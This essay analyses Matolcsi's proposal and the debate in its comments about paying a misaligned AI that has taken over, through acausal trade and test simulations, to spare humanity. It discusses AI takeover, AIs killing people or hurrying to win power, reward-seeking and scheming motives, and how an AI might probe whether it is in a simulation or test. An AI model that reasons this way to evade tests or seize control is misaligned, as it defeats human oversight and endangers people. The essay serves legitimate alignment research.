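The race may also begin before any AI has control. Matolcsi would reduce the AI's payment for each person it kills during the takeover, but admits that this won't restrain an AI hurrying to win before humans or other AIs stop it. Suppose a very destructive attack raises its chance of getting the universe by one percentage point. If it holds back, it gives up a hundredth of a universe in expectation, and winners with a 10% share would have to offer 9% of what they have to make up for that. Matolcsi thinks such an AI would probably leave Papua New Guinea alone but would use nuclear weapons on the United States if that brought it closer to power.

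### An AI that needs very little

An AI might want only to survive, to protect its reward signal (the score it receives in training), or to complete a task that is hard but limited. Such an AI has little use for more galaxies, so it loses almost nothing from the delay that sparing people causes. The remaining part of c is p, the added risk that people will stop it from getting what it wants.

Matolcsi thinks the winners could ask such an AI for much more than Earth. They would simulate AIs that have just taken over and let each one survive, or complete its task, with a probability that depends on how it behaved.

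| What the AI does in the simulation | Its chance of getting what it wants |
|---|---|
| Builds a successor aligned with humans, which will protect it, and hands over power | 100% |
| Keeps power but leaves people safe and free on Earth | 50% |
| Harms people unnecessarily | At most 25% |

Even the worst-behaved AI can earn a chance of survival, because Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to be better off for having existed. This is partly for moral reasons and partly to keep the offer from being a threat, which a rational AI might ignore. To avoid encouraging takeovers, Matolcsi adds a rule for a capable AI that chooses not to scheme and lets training change its goals. The winners would restore the version from before the change and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then handed power to an aligned successor.

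The clearing condition applies here too, with s, the probability the AI gives to being in one of these simulations, in place of w. Leaving people alive raises its chance of survival in the simulation by 25 percentage points, and exposes it to the risk p outside. It should spare them if

s × 0.25 > (1 − s) × p

If s is 10%, this holds for any risk up to 2.8%. Handing over power earns the AI another 50 points, for which it should accept up to 5.6% more risk. If s is only 1%, the AI should still accept a risk of about 0.25% to spare people and another 0.5% to hand over power. These risks are far larger than the one in a billion that could outweigh every other drawback for an AI that wants the whole universe. The winners can offer a quarter of everything this AI cares about, using only the computing power needed to keep it running.

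Anyone else with a large computer can make the same offer. A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* predicts that other civilisations will also simulate such AIs to get their resources. If one bidder asks for a universe in return for a guarantee of survival, another can offer a better guarantee, and the bidding continues until bidders must offer about as much as the AI's resources are worth. Matolcsi largely agreed that this makes the bigger bargain unlikely to work, but had some hope that humans would be the first simulators the AI thought of and would get their concessions first. The original post had already suggested that the AI could conquer the universe and then simulate its own early life, granting survival to every copy of itself. Matolcsi did not know whether an AI would prefer this to handing over power.

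Competition is much less of a threat if humans make only the smaller request, that the AI leave people alive on Earth. Most other bidders would want the AI's galaxies, and the AI could hand over nearly all of them and still spare Earth. The same commenter points out that humans can also trade with whoever ends up with the AI's resources. If that buyer is a maximiser, the price would again depend on how patient it is and whether it has rivals.

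An AI with limited wants won't necessarily leave Earth alone. Greenblatt notes that an AI might have no interest in rapid industrial expansion, or might dislike change. But if several AIs hold some power and even a few want to expand, those few will unless the others coordinate with them or fight them. An AI with no wish to expand could also kill people as a side effect of something else.

### AIs that want reward

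Developers already see AIs do unintended things, such as training on the test set, to score well on tasks. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) uses the term "fitness-seeking" for motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. The simplest example is a reward-seeker, which wants a high score on its current task. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a fitness-seeker wants influence over how the AI behaves in deployment, or something that leads almost directly to that influence, while a schemer wants what the influence would let it achieve.

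Many fitness-seekers could be satisfied with few resources, and many don't care what happens years from now. A reward-seeker that cares only about its current task would lose nothing if space colonisation were delayed, but the winners could influence it only by making it suspect that the task was in a simulation where they set the score.

Redwood Research thinks that fitness-seekers might respond to remote incentives, meaning rewards from someone who has no access to the project that built them. It treats this as a danger, because people or other AIs trying to seize power could also win the fitness-seekers' help with small rewards. It recommends that developers try to build AIs that respond only to the developers' own incentives. Such an AI would be safer before a takeover but would also ignore an offer from the winners.

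An AI that is easy to satisfy could still take over. Once it is capable enough, seizing control may become the most reliable way to get even the little it wants. Its motives could also change while it is in use. If one copy develops an ambitious long-term goal, it might spread that goal to other copies through shared memory, and the AI that finally took over would no longer spare humans in exchange for something small.

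People alive now could also take advantage of AI preferences that take few resources to satisfy, without any acausal trade. Redwood Research suggests that developers give AIs with such preferences most of what they want for as long as they appear to cooperate, which would leave them less reason to rebel or to accept someone else's offer. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares a reward-motivated AI to a hungry dog, which may obey its trainer for food but is much less inclined to help if it has found a spilled stash. An AI that already has most of what it wants might likewise turn down the winners' offer, which would come from very far away.

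### When no price exists

Christiano mentions that an AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. If any planet would do, the winners could build data centres on other planets, and the price would be trivial. If the AI cares only about Earth, the winners have just one to offer in each branch, and people live on it. With 10% of the measure, they would need nine Earths for every one they had. With more than half of the measure, they could make the trade, but they would have to give up their own Earth to save the Earths in other branches.

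Other AIs might want things that the winners refuse to provide. Developers train AIs on human data, so Matolcsi finds it plausible that an AI will have strong preferences about people or other sentient beings. Some of these preferences would be harmless enough to satisfy. For example, Matolcsi thinks the winners could treat an AI that wants to fill space with rats on heroin like a paperclip maximiser. But giving ten planets to an AI that wanted to do something monstrous with them would itself be an atrocity.

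Matolcsi proposes negotiating a substitute. An AI that loves fox-hunting might get 30 planets instead of 10 if it hunts only robot foxes that can't feel anything. It would find them less authentic but still enjoyable. If an AI values the substitute at a fraction v of the real thing, the winners must give it 1/v times as much, so the fox-hunter's deal makes sense if v is at least a third.

Winners could easily afford such a markup if the AI is patient and has no rivals. Even if the AI valued the substitute at only a thousandth of the real thing, winners with a 10% share could cover a month's delay with less than one part in six million of their resources. They might also have reason to offer much more, since Matolcsi points out that even a total utilitarian might pay a great deal to stop an AI from filling its universe with something horrible.

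No payment can work if v is zero. An AI might care only about what happens to the people in its own branch, and want something for them that the winners would regard as worse than death. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to harm the people now alive, because on reflection it would probably prefer something less specific. If one did, a small incentive would probably not stop it. Matolcsi accepts that compromise may be impossible with some AIs, and expects such an AI to destroy Earth even if it suspects it is in a simulation, because cooperating would get it nothing it wants.

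## Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one

The winners can compensate most AIs that want resources with planets, and *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* describes a concrete way to do this. As in Nelson's 2007 proposal, the deal is a test that a real AI can't rule out being in.

### How the test works

The winners first use their own superintelligent AI to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. Each simulation has to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over the world but hasn't yet built successors far smarter than itself. Matolcsi expects computer simulations to be good enough for this. If they aren't, the winners could set aside real planets, let life evolve there until it builds AI, and surround each planet with fake stars so nobody on it notices what is happening in the rest of the universe.

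Some of the simulated AIs will be misaligned and take over. To earn the reward, such an AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI without otherwise harming people, and then rewrite its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm them. The rewriting may be hard, since the AI has to solve its own version of the alignment problem. It can take as long as it needs, but it has to finish before it becomes much smarter or learns much more about the world, because after that it might be able to work out whether its world is real.

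The winners then check the AI's work. If it has bound itself properly, they reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes so long as it doesn't torture anyone. If it harms people, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before it has bound itself, they stop it and give it at most a server to run on. Forbidden tests include building very clever successors, running experiments that would take a lot of computing power to simulate, and colonising space on a large scale, which would force the simulators to model a much bigger world.

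The AI has to bind itself to spare people before it expands. A real AI that has done so can go on to conquer everything except Earth. As its territory grows, it will become more confident that it was never in a simulation, because few simulators would build so large a world, but by then it can no longer reverse its commitment.

Matolcsi would offer fewer planets for a worse outcome. An AI that permanently leaves some human population alive and free gets two planets, even after deductions for the people it kills during the takeover. So does an AI that kills everyone physically but runs their scanned minds in a virtual world, if the copies have experiences like the originals'. An AI that also improves life on Earth, in ways its inhabitants don't really object to, can get another ten.

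The simulated worlds may contain beings that can suffer. Matolcsi wants them and the AIs to end up glad to have existed, and he would prefer the simulated people to be unconscious replicas or actors from outside the simulation. The winners couldn't make every simulated AI unconscious too, because a sentient AI in the real world would then know that it wasn't in a simulation. Matolcsi accepts that his rule leaves a gap, since an AI that was always miserable could conclude that no decent simulator would have created it and that it could safely kill everyone.

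### The odds at which the AI should accept

Take an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. On Matolcsi's figures, sparing people gains it ten planets if it is in one of the winners' simulations and loses it one planet if it isn't. If s is the probability it gives to being in one, it should spare people when

s × 10 > (1 − s) × 1

By our calculation, this holds when s is more than 1 in 11, or about 9%. The threshold would be 1 in 3 for the two-planet payment and 1 in 21 for twenty planets.

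Only simulations run by people who want to protect humans count towards s. Matolcsi thinks an AI on Earth would naturally suspect that its simulators were descendants of Earth. These could be humans or the successors of a misaligned AI, but humans would have at least as good a reason to simulate this period. If the AI thinks it has an even chance of being in a simulation, and that humans run a fifth of such simulations, s is 10%, which is barely enough. Matolcsi admits that the AI might think of so many possible simulators, with so many different aims, that it stops trying to please any of them, though he finds this unlikely. He wrote the post mainly to give a future AI evidence that some humans would carry out the plan.

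The AI could also estimate s from the number of simulations that winners run. In the comments, Matolcsi gives an example in which half of all civilisations win and each winner runs two simulations of an AI takeover. Out of 100 civilisations, 50 lose control in real takeovers and the other 50 run 100 simulated ones. An AI that knows only that it has just taken over a planet is therefore in a simulation with probability 100/150, or 2/3. By sparing people, it gains 6.7 planets on average and loses a third of one. Matolcsi argues that details such as the local gravity or the name of the AI's creator shouldn't change the estimate if they are no more surprising in a simulation than in reality.

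If the winners hold a share w of the measure and each runs N simulations, the odds that the AI is in a simulation are w × N to 1 − w. Putting these odds into the condition above gives

w × N × 10 > (1 − w) × 1

This is the clearing condition again, with resources counted in planets and their transfer treated as certain. Each winner gives N × 10 planets in total, and each AI gives up one. With a 10% share, each winner needs one simulation. With a 1% share each needs ten, and with a share of one in a million each needs 100,000.

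Matolcsi calls ten "obviously a made-up number", and it is far too low for an AI that minds delay. At Ord's rate of three galaxies a year, the AI loses a quarter of a galaxy for each month of delay. Matolcsi would find out how much the simulated AI expected to lose and pay it significantly more. Greenblatt also thinks the exact scheme would probably fail because the payment is wrong, and expects the winners to find a much better version. The ten is therefore more useful as a ratio, with the winners paying ten units for each unit the AI gives up, which keeps the threshold at 1 in 11.

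### Whether the number of simulations matters

Soares dismisses the simulations on the grounds that a paperclip maximiser cares how many paperclips exist across all of reality, regardless of how many copies of itself exist, so it never has to determine which kind of branch it is in.

Soares's first comment, which misread the offer as a request for the whole universe, made this point with an extreme case. Suppose that humanity survives in only a billionth of reality but simulates the AI a trillion times there. Going by the number of copies, the AI is a thousand times more likely to be in a simulation than not. It would still get more of what it wants by seizing the universe in front of it, because everything in a billionth of reality is worth much less to it than a universe in nearly all the rest. After Greenblatt replied, Soares added a correction accepting the smaller request, but maintained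 that neither the simulations nor their number contributed to the argument.

By our calculation, an AI that does count copies would reach the same answer in Soares's example, as long as it also considered each copy's share. If the winners split their universe among a trillion simulated AIs, each gets a trillionth of it. Even if the odds are a thousand to one that the AI is in a simulation, its expected gain is only a billionth of its expected loss. The extra copies make it more likely that the AI is in a simulation, but they reduce its share in the same proportion.

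The number of copies also cancels out of the smaller request. Suppose the winners hold 10% of the measure, each winner has ten million planets to spend, and each AI must give up one planet to spare people. The table shows our figures for three ways of dividing the payment.

| Simulations per winner | Planets paid to each AI | Chance the AI is in a simulation | Expected gain (planets) | Expected loss (planets) | Gain divided by loss |
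|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10% | 1 million | 0.9 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 99.1% | 9,911 | 0.0089 | 1.1 million |
| 1 million | 10 | 99.9991% | 10 | 0.000009 | 1.1 million |

The middle columns don't matter to an AI that adds up planets across reality. In every row it gains 0.1 × 10 million planets, which is a million, and loses 0.9 × 1. It values a million simulations that each give it ten planets the same as one simulation that gives it ten million. Habryka called the simulations mostly a distraction and would have ended the post after explaining the link with acausal trade.

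### Why Matolcsi would still run them

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi agrees that the two offers are equivalent for an AI that maximises expected value. He would keep the simulations because the first AI to take over may not reason so consistently, just as most humans don't. It might dismiss a small chance of a huge prize but take the offer seriously if it was almost certainly in a simulation. Such an AI would reject the offer in the first row of the table and accept the one in the last. Matolcsi expects the simulations to use few resources compared with the planets given away, so the winners would lose little by dividing those planets among a million AIs.

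Simulations might also sway an AI that follows causal decision theory, meaning that it judges an action only by what the action causes. Nothing this AI does in its own branch can cause anyone in another branch to make paperclips, so it would reject a pure trade between branches. But if it might be in a simulation, sparing people might cause the simulators to hand over planets. One participant in a later discussion, *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, also thinks that simulations make trade possible under causal decision theory. Another doubts that anyone understands decision theory well enough to be sure that acausal trade happens.

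The sceptic also points out that there are too many civilisations for anyone to simulate them all. Traders would have to set their terms from the statistics of a sample, so a civilisation could benefit from trade without contributing its share. The reply is that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each should be simulated about a million times, and simulators can reward only those that reward others. Free-riding is less of a problem for Matolcsi's scheme, because the planets go only to AIs whose conduct the winners have watched.

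Matolcsi also suggests choosing the simulated worlds so that the AI takes the winners more seriously. In some, humanity could be even less coordinated than it is in reality, so that an AI in a badly run world would suspect that better-run civilisations were watching. Others could have a much smaller universe, which would suggest to the AI that its simulators had far more to offer. The winners could also tamper with a simulated AI's reasoning so that it underestimated humanity's chances, which would give a real AI less reason to trust its own low estimate. Matolcsi isn't sure this last idea is ethical. Greenblatt objects that such choices matter only if the AI follows causal decision theory or is otherwise bad at this kind of reasoning.

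Habryka doubts that causal decision theory is common even among humans, because they don't respond to threats the way it recommends. Habryka also warns that anyone who fools young superintelligences will probably face retaliation from mature ones. Matolcsi replies that he isn't trying to fool them into acting against their interests, and that every deal he offers leaves the AI better off.

Soares sees the offer as a threat in one case, where the AI cares about its own experiences and gives more weight to those that more of its copies have. The winners change what most of its experiences will be by creating a trillion copies and making their fate depend on whether the AI obeys. If they knew it would refuse, they would have no reason to create the copies, and it would be better off. Soares therefore expects a sensible AI of this kind to ignore the offer. Matolcsi answers that the offer is for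 paperclip maximisers, and that nobody is threatening to destroy any paperclips.

The simulations are then useful mainly for AIs that can take over the world but reason less consistently about such offers. Soares objects that this relies on the AI being irrational in one precise way, and that people are no better at arranging that than at aligning the AI. But the winners don't need to arrange it, because the same ten million planets also satisfy an AI that ignores the number of copies. Dividing the planets among many simulations can therefore only widen the range of AIs that accept.

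Another commenter, Ape in the coat, thinks the scheme is unfair because the simulators know more than the AI does, and compares them to someone who tosses a coin, looks at it, and then offers a bet on heads at 99 to 1. But that person profits from what they can see, while the simulators reward any AI they see spare its simulated humans. The simulators benefit from what other AIs do in branches they can't observe.

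### Simulations run by the AI

A victorious AI could run simulations too. In a comment, Lucius Bushnaq imagines that the AI kills everyone, takes over the universe and then simulates many societies that are about to build AI. The simulations can be crude, as long as they fool a young AI. In them, the young AI can pursue its goals without interference. An AI that has just taken over could then no longer conclude from the large number of simulations that humans were probably testing it.

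Bushnaq argues that if humanity had only a tiny chance of winning, the AI could do this with far fewer resources than the humans use. To check this with the same method as before, suppose that the winners hold 1% of the measure and run a million simulations each. The AIs hold the other 99%, so each needs to run only about 101,000 to bring a young AI's chance of being in a human simulation below 1 in 11. But if the winners hold 50%, each AI needs about ten million, ten times as many as each winner runs. Each AI needs fewer simulations than each winner only if the winners hold less than 1/11 of the measure.

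Matolcsi replies that running the simulations would take relatively few resources, but that the AI would also have to reward the AIs inside them and offer more than humanity does. Our calculation supports this. A young AI can ignore the possibility that it is in a simulation whose owner will give it nothing, because its choice there would not change what it gets. It still has to weigh its chance of gaining ten planets from humans against its chance of losing one in reality, and the ratio between those chances stays the same however many simulations without rewards the AIs run. The counter-move therefore works only on a young AI that counts copies and ignores what each would receive.

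An AI would find it difficult to outbid the humans because some of them would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, and Matolcsi thinks an AI with linear returns wouldn't make such a deal. It would also have no reason to try if the winners' offer meets the clearing condition, because persuading its younger self to kill everyone would then leave it with fewer paperclips across all branches.

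### Why humanity's share depends on its chance of winning

Bushnaq doubts that this arms race would be necessary. A paperclip maximiser with a good decision theory would do whatever led to the most paperclips, so it would consider only humanity's chance of winning and how many extra paperclips the winners would make. Bushnaq compares this to ordinary negotiation. Alice and Bob both want a chocolate pie, and both think that Alice would very probably win a fight over it. They may agree that Bob gets a small piece, in proportion to his chance of winning, and Alice gets the rest. Bob can't get a bigger piece by promising to simulate Alice many times if he wins.

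The clearing condition leads to the same conclusion, since even winners who give away everything can buy at most w / (1 − w) of each AI's universe. Extra simulations can't raise this limit, because every planet the winners give away comes from their own branches. Bushnaq concludes that if humanity's share is enough to keep people alive for only a year, they will get only a year, but sees no reason to expect a year rather than an hour or a billion years.

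Greenblatt agrees that humans can't trick an AI out of more than anyone else could, but replies that they need very little, because one part in 100 million of expected resources should be enough to keep the AI from killing everyone. Greenblatt guesses that evolved life controls about half of all resources, and thinks that survival would still be fairly easy to buy if the share were only a thousandth. Even then, the limit on what winners can buy would be 100,000 times the amount Greenblatt says should be enough.

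The losses a patient AI without rivals would face support Greenblatt's figure of one part in 100 million. That is about 600 times what such an AI would lose from a month's delay, and 50 times what it would lose from a year's. Keeping humans alive after the delay takes almost nothing from such an AI, so if humanity can buy one year of survival, it can almost certainly buy a billion. But Greenblatt's figure would be far too small for an AI that discounts the future at 10% a year.

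## How much the winners would be willing to pay

The AI gets only what the winners decide to spend, however much they own. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt proposed that the winners give one part in a million of their universe in exchange for less than one part in 100 million of the AI's. This offer made Soares concede, but Greenblatt had made the payment large to avoid arguments about whether it was enough, and thought the winners could probably pay much less.

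The two universes have equal measure, so the winning share is 50%. Rearranging the clearing condition gives the smallest share at which any offer works:

w > c / (c + f × q)

If payment is certain, Greenblatt's offer works whenever the winners' share is above 1 in 101, which allows for nearly a hundred losing branches for every winning one. Greenblatt also considered a more cautious case, in which the winners, human and other species together, hold 1% of the measure and spend a millionth of their resources. Multiplying the two gives one part in 100 million, which only just covers Matolcsi's upper estimate for a year's delay.

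### The budgets people have proposed

Matolcsi proposes a smaller budget of one part in ten million. He thinks humanity could raise this "quite easily" because enough people now alive care about their friends and families surviving. Greenblatt also expects decent results from a total payment of about that size, and better results from a larger one, but warns that changing how an AI behaves during the takeover itself would take much more. Elsewhere in the thread, Greenblatt imagines civilisations that would each spend up to a thousandth of their resources to avoid dying.

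Matolcsi also puts the budget in terms of people. Suppose that humans keep control of their AI within a few years and divide the universe equally among the eight billion people now alive. He doesn't expect exactly this, but thinks it might be a decent model. Eighty people would then own one part in 100 million, which is his upper estimate of what the AI loses from a year's delay. He adds that compensating the AI would take the shares of somewhat more than 80 people, because the winning share may be below 50% and the AI should get a margin.

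We calculate that buying human survival would take everything owned by 720 people if the winning share were 10%, and by about 7,900 people if it were 1%. Far fewer people would be needed if sparing humans delayed the AI by only a month and the AI had no alien rivals. In that case, one person could pay with 14% of their holdings at a winning share of 50%. At 10%, the price would be everything one person owned and about a fifth of what a second person owned.

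These budgets are guesses about what people would do with wealth that nobody has yet had, but what people do now offers some evidence. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people would spend much more on all sorts of goals, such as preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano was arguing that an AI might care about humans to a similarly small degree, but the comparison gives a sense of what the winners might pay. As a share of the same income, Matolcsi's budget comes to $10 million a year for the whole world, or half a cent for a household that earns $50,000. A budget of one part in a thousand comes to $100 billion.

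A trillionth of a universe would not be enough, because the winners would need 94% of the measure to cover even a month's delay. Christiano also thinks humans would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive. A billionth would cover a month's delay if the winners had 1.7% of the measure, or a year's delay if they had 17%. The table below gives our figures for the larger budgets, assuming payment is certain.

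| Winners' budget (f) | One month's delay, no alien rivals (c = 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹) | One year's delay, no alien rivals (c = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰) | One year's delay, Matolcsi's upper estimate (c = 10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten million | 0.017% (1 in 5,900) | 0.2% (1 in 500) | 9% (1 in 11) |
| One in a million | 0.0017% (1 in 59,000) | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | 1% (1 in 101) |
| One in a thousand | 1 in 59 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 100,000 |

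Matolcsi's budget of one part in ten million therefore has little room to spare at his own most pessimistic cost, since the deal fails if the winning share falls below about 9%. He says that humanity's chance of success would have to be "really quite low" before the winners couldn't pay with a small fraction of their resources, which is true if they are prepared to raise the fraction. If alien rivals surround the AI, it loses three times as much from a year's delay, and the winners would need a 23% share. For a patient AI that loses only a month, the same budget works at any share above about one in 5,900.

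### Why some winners would refuse

The offer of ten planets for one understates what the winners would have to give up. If the branches have equal measure, the winners have to compensate the AI for at least the quarter of a galaxy it loses by waiting a month. We estimate that they give up about 25 billion stars for each Earth they save.

A total utilitarian would find this a terrible exchange. Even if only one in a thousand of those stars had a planet that people could settle, the winners would be giving up 25 million inhabited planets to rescue one. Although the payment is a tiny part of what they own, a total utilitarian would judge it by how many lives it could support.

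Soares doubts that the trade would be worthwhile even with no transaction costs, because he guesses that one large universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones. Two people can enjoy themselves more in one room than in separate rooms. But this makes little difference if the winners give up only a tiny share of their universe. Suppose a universe's value is proportional to the square of its size, so doubling its size makes it four times as good. Winners who give up one part in ten million of their universe would then lose about two parts in ten million of its value, instead of one. They might still refuse, but mainly because a single Earth adds so little to the total.

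Another objection is that winners who want more humans to exist can create them in their own branch. Habryka wasn't sure whether saving humanity in other branches was better than simulating Earth, or rebuilding it as a reserve, in the branch where humans won. Either would be a lot easier, and a rebuilt Earth takes up one planet instead of a quarter of a galaxy. Another commenter suggested asking the AI only to make everyone's death painless, since the winners could then simulate the same people themselves.

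Whether these are good substitutes depends on what the winners are trying to achieve. Simulating Earth in their own branch adds happy lives and may continue the lives of copies of the people who died, but it does not stop the AI from killing people in its branch. Greenblatt thinks that people with ordinary moral views care about what happens in "base reality", the world that isn't inside anyone's simulation, and would not see running simulations as a way of saving people. On those views, Greenblatt thinks it is perfectly normal to rescue strangers who would have done the same for you.

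A commenter argued that the wish to save one Earth per AI is hard to make consistent. Someone who only wants human society to continue somewhere already has that, because the winners exist. Someone who wants as many human societies as possible should create more of them, not just one per AI. Matolcsi conceded that this was probably right, and said such arguments had made him more sympathetic to total utilitarianism over the previous year. But he thinks of his conflicting moral views as factions in a parliament, where the common-sense factions still hold far more than one in a hundred million seats and would vote to spend a little on stopping people from being killed.

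This seems a reasonable reply for anyone who is divided in this way. If the common-sense factions control 1% of someone's resources, they need to spend only a hundred-thousandth of their share to meet Matolcsi's budget. The reply doesn't apply to someone who has no such faction left.

Matolcsi also answers that most winners don't need to agree. People who want to pay can use their own resources, while total utilitarians spend theirs on something else. To raise one part in ten million, one person in a thousand would have to give one part in 10,000 of what they owned. This is a good answer if individuals control their own shares of the universe. It fails if a single government or AI allocates everything according to total utilitarianism. Matolcsi says that a future in which nobody disagreed with total utilitarianism, or nobody could act on other values, wouldn't sound very glorious. He may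 be right, but that isn't evidence that humanity will avoid such a future.

He is harsher about people who warn that AI will kill everyone's children but wouldn't commit a billionth of humanity's future resources to preventing it. He thinks they should admit that they care mostly about filling the universe with good things. Habryka replied that losing humanity's whole future is vastly worse than losing a few billion people, and that most people's ethics imply this. Someone who holds this view gets little from the trade, since it saves the people on Earth but leaves the AI with nearly all the galaxies.

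### Whether later people would keep the promise

Winners who can afford the payment and promised it beforehand may still change their minds. In the first comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Buck advised Matolcsi not to commit to the scheme, because acausal trade could be dangerous in ways nobody understands yet. Buck thought it better to commit only to thinking carefully about the argument once humanity had succeeded. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, doubted that commitment was even possible, since nothing people do today would bind them after the transformation that success would bring. The AI then can't know whether the winners will pay, and Wei Dai thought this weakened the argument considerably.

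Matolcsi said he wanted a commitment so that his future self would keep his side of the bargain even when he was no longer afraid. He now fears that AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a small fraction of the universe to prevent it seems obviously worthwhile. But if he survives, he may think it over calmly a million years later, decide that he is a total utilitarian after all, and keep his "10 juicy planets".

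Wei Dai compared this to a child who vows to spend all their money on comic books and action figures if they ever get rich. The adult would ignore the vow. Matolcsi replied that the adult would probably keep a solemn promise to spend only one part in 100 million of their money on action figures, which would be $10 for someone with a billion dollars.

But Wei Dai did not think money was a good comparison. Money has diminishing returns, partly because people use up their best opportunities to spend it. Utilitarians who spend resources directly on what they ultimately value won't have diminishing returns, so one part in 100 million will matter much more to them. If they own the whole reachable universe, that share is about 200 galaxies. Wei Dai also doubted that future people would feel they owed their former selves anything.

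This is a serious problem for Matolcsi's budget. He proposes it because the winners have so little at stake, but the stake seems small mainly to people with diminishing returns, who would probably pay without a promise. The promise is needed for people who come to have linear returns, and they have the most reason to break it.

Greenblatt thinks a promise is useful only in narrow circumstances. Winners who care about other branches as much as their own can pay when the time comes, without having promised. A promise helps people who care less about other branches but treat their own decision as evidence of what similar people elsewhere will decide. If they promise before they know whether they will win, they learn that their counterparts have probably promised too, and they benefit from those promises if they turn out to need rescuing.

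Soares also thinks that the winners could pay without having promised to. The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue someone from the desert only if the driver predicts that the person will pay once they reach a town. Soares would pay at the cash machine, even without an earlier commitment, because imagining not paying means imagining dying in the desert. Some competent civilisations might reason the same way about branches where they would have lost, and prefer a reality in which everyone lives and the winners are slightly poorer.

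Matolcsi eventually settled on a weaker promise. If humanity wins and he lives to see it, he will remember how frightening the uncertainty was. He will argue for the scheme, and spend a significant part of his own resources on it if necessary, provided it would take only a small fraction of the universe and no unforeseen objection has turned up. He invited others to make the same promise. If each owned an equal share and gave a tenth of it, 13 such people could cover a month's delay at a winning share of 10%.

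People are more easily believed when they make deals with AIs in their own world. *Risk-Averse AIs*, published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes paying misaligned AIs small sums to cooperate. It argues that these promises are credible because the AIs will know that the payments cost people little, and because people can build a long record of paying. The winners' payments may also cost them little, but an AI in another branch can never check whether they have paid anyone.

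### What doubt does to the price

If the AI thinks the promised payment has only a 50% chance of being made, q is one half and the price doubles. For a month's delay at a 10% winning share, the price rises from 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the winners' resources.

Matolcsi's budget easily covers this. By our calculation, the AI would still wait a month in return for one part in ten million if it gave the promise as little as a 0.16% chance. With no alien rivals, it would accept a year's delay if q were above 1.8%. But at Matolcsi's upper estimate for a year, q would have to be above 90%. If q is one half, the smallest winning share for that case rises from 9% to 17%.

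Payments made in error also reduce q. If the winners pay a fraction a of the AIs that spare people and a fraction b of those that don't, sparing people raises an AI's chance of payment by only a − b, so q equals a − b. If the winners reward 70% of the AIs that spare people but mistakenly reward 20% of those that kill them, q is one half. They could raise q by rewarding more of the first group or fewer of the second.

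If the AI is still too poor at predicting the winners during the takeover, when sparing people costs it most, q is zero for that period and no payment can affect what it does. Greenblatt thinks a binding, well-specified commitment from humanity might solve this, since the AI could read the terms instead of working them out. But Wei Dai thinks people can't make such a commitment. Greenblatt also suggests that publishing a likely payment policy would at least make the prediction easier.

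Buck notes that an AI could let people live until it can run powerful simulations, then kill them if it finds that the trade won't work, though it couldn't recover the lost time. Greenblatt adds that the AI would lose much less by killing everyone and keeping scans of their brains. An AI unsure whether the trade will work might prefer this, because it would be delayed by about two days instead of a month and could still make the trade later. Winners who want people to survive in their own bodies would have to make it clear that they would pay more for that.

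### Competing offers

Humans in other branches may have to compete with others who want something from the AI. Soares imagines an AI in another lost branch that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser will turn its last planet into staples. To buy human survival, the winners would have to beat that offer.

To include this in the clearing condition, let m be the amount the best rival would give the AI for each unit of its resources, counted as a multiple of what the AI could get by using that unit itself and weighted by measure. If m is above 1, the condition becomes

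w × f × q > m × (1 − w) × c

Soares's rival offers two planets for one, so m is 2 if the branches have equal measure. This doubles the winners' price, as does a q of one half. If both apply, the price quadruples, and at a winning share of 10% the winners would have to pay 36 units instead of 9 for each unit the AI gives up.

A staple maximiser has no reason to make that offer, though. If the two branches have equal measure, it would give up two planets of staples to get one. It would gain only if the paperclip maximiser's branch had more than twice the measure of its own, but then its two planets would be worth less to the paperclip maximiser than the one it was asking for. If both AIs have linear returns and are equally good at making staples and paperclips, neither can gain by offering the other more than the other already gets from its own resources, so m never rises above 1.

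AIs might do better by making objects that serve two purposes, such as Matolcsi's example of something that is both a paperclip and a corkscrew. Matolcsi thinks this doesn't really affect the deal over Earth, because the winners could make such objects too, so their payment would become more valuable along with the AI's own resources.

A rival could raise the price if it had diminishing returns and wanted something in this particular branch. Matolcsi expects such rivals to be rare, because few will already have anything here that they want to protect. A civilisation that wants the people themselves might be an exception. Greenblatt imagines aliens willing to spend a huge part of their resources to perform rituals on people, but doubts that they would outbid everyone else. They might not need to, since an AI that has scanned people's minds can sell copies to any number of buyers, although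 living people on an intact Earth are harder to share.

The winners' budget also has competing uses. Soares suggests that a competent civilisation might contain a few rogues who had a small chance of launching a dangerous AI too early. The civilisation could study what that AI would have wanted and make it an offer, which would be a better use of its insurance money than paying AIs built by strangers. Soares expects many such opportunities, and thinks they could use up the whole budget before any of it went to helping a civilisation like ours. This would reduce f for the branches least like the winners' own, even if the AIs there asked for very little.

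Soares suspects that the winners would have to pay almost everything they own, if they could afford the trade at all. Competing offers are very unlikely to push the price that high. With a 10% winning share and a month's delay, that would require a rival who values the AI's resources about 6.5 billion times as highly as the AI does. Soares's pessimism depends much more on the winning share being extremely small.

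## Soares's threshold of 75 quantum coincidences

A commenter on Soares's 2022 essay asked why humans in branches where alignment succeeded couldn't pay for neighbouring branches where it failed. Soares replied that branches lose measure exponentially fast. He said that if humanity is 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from successful alignment, and the AI has linear returns, the survivors couldn't easily buy the losers even one star with everything they had. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* quotes this answer, and much of the post's comment thread is an argument about the number 75.

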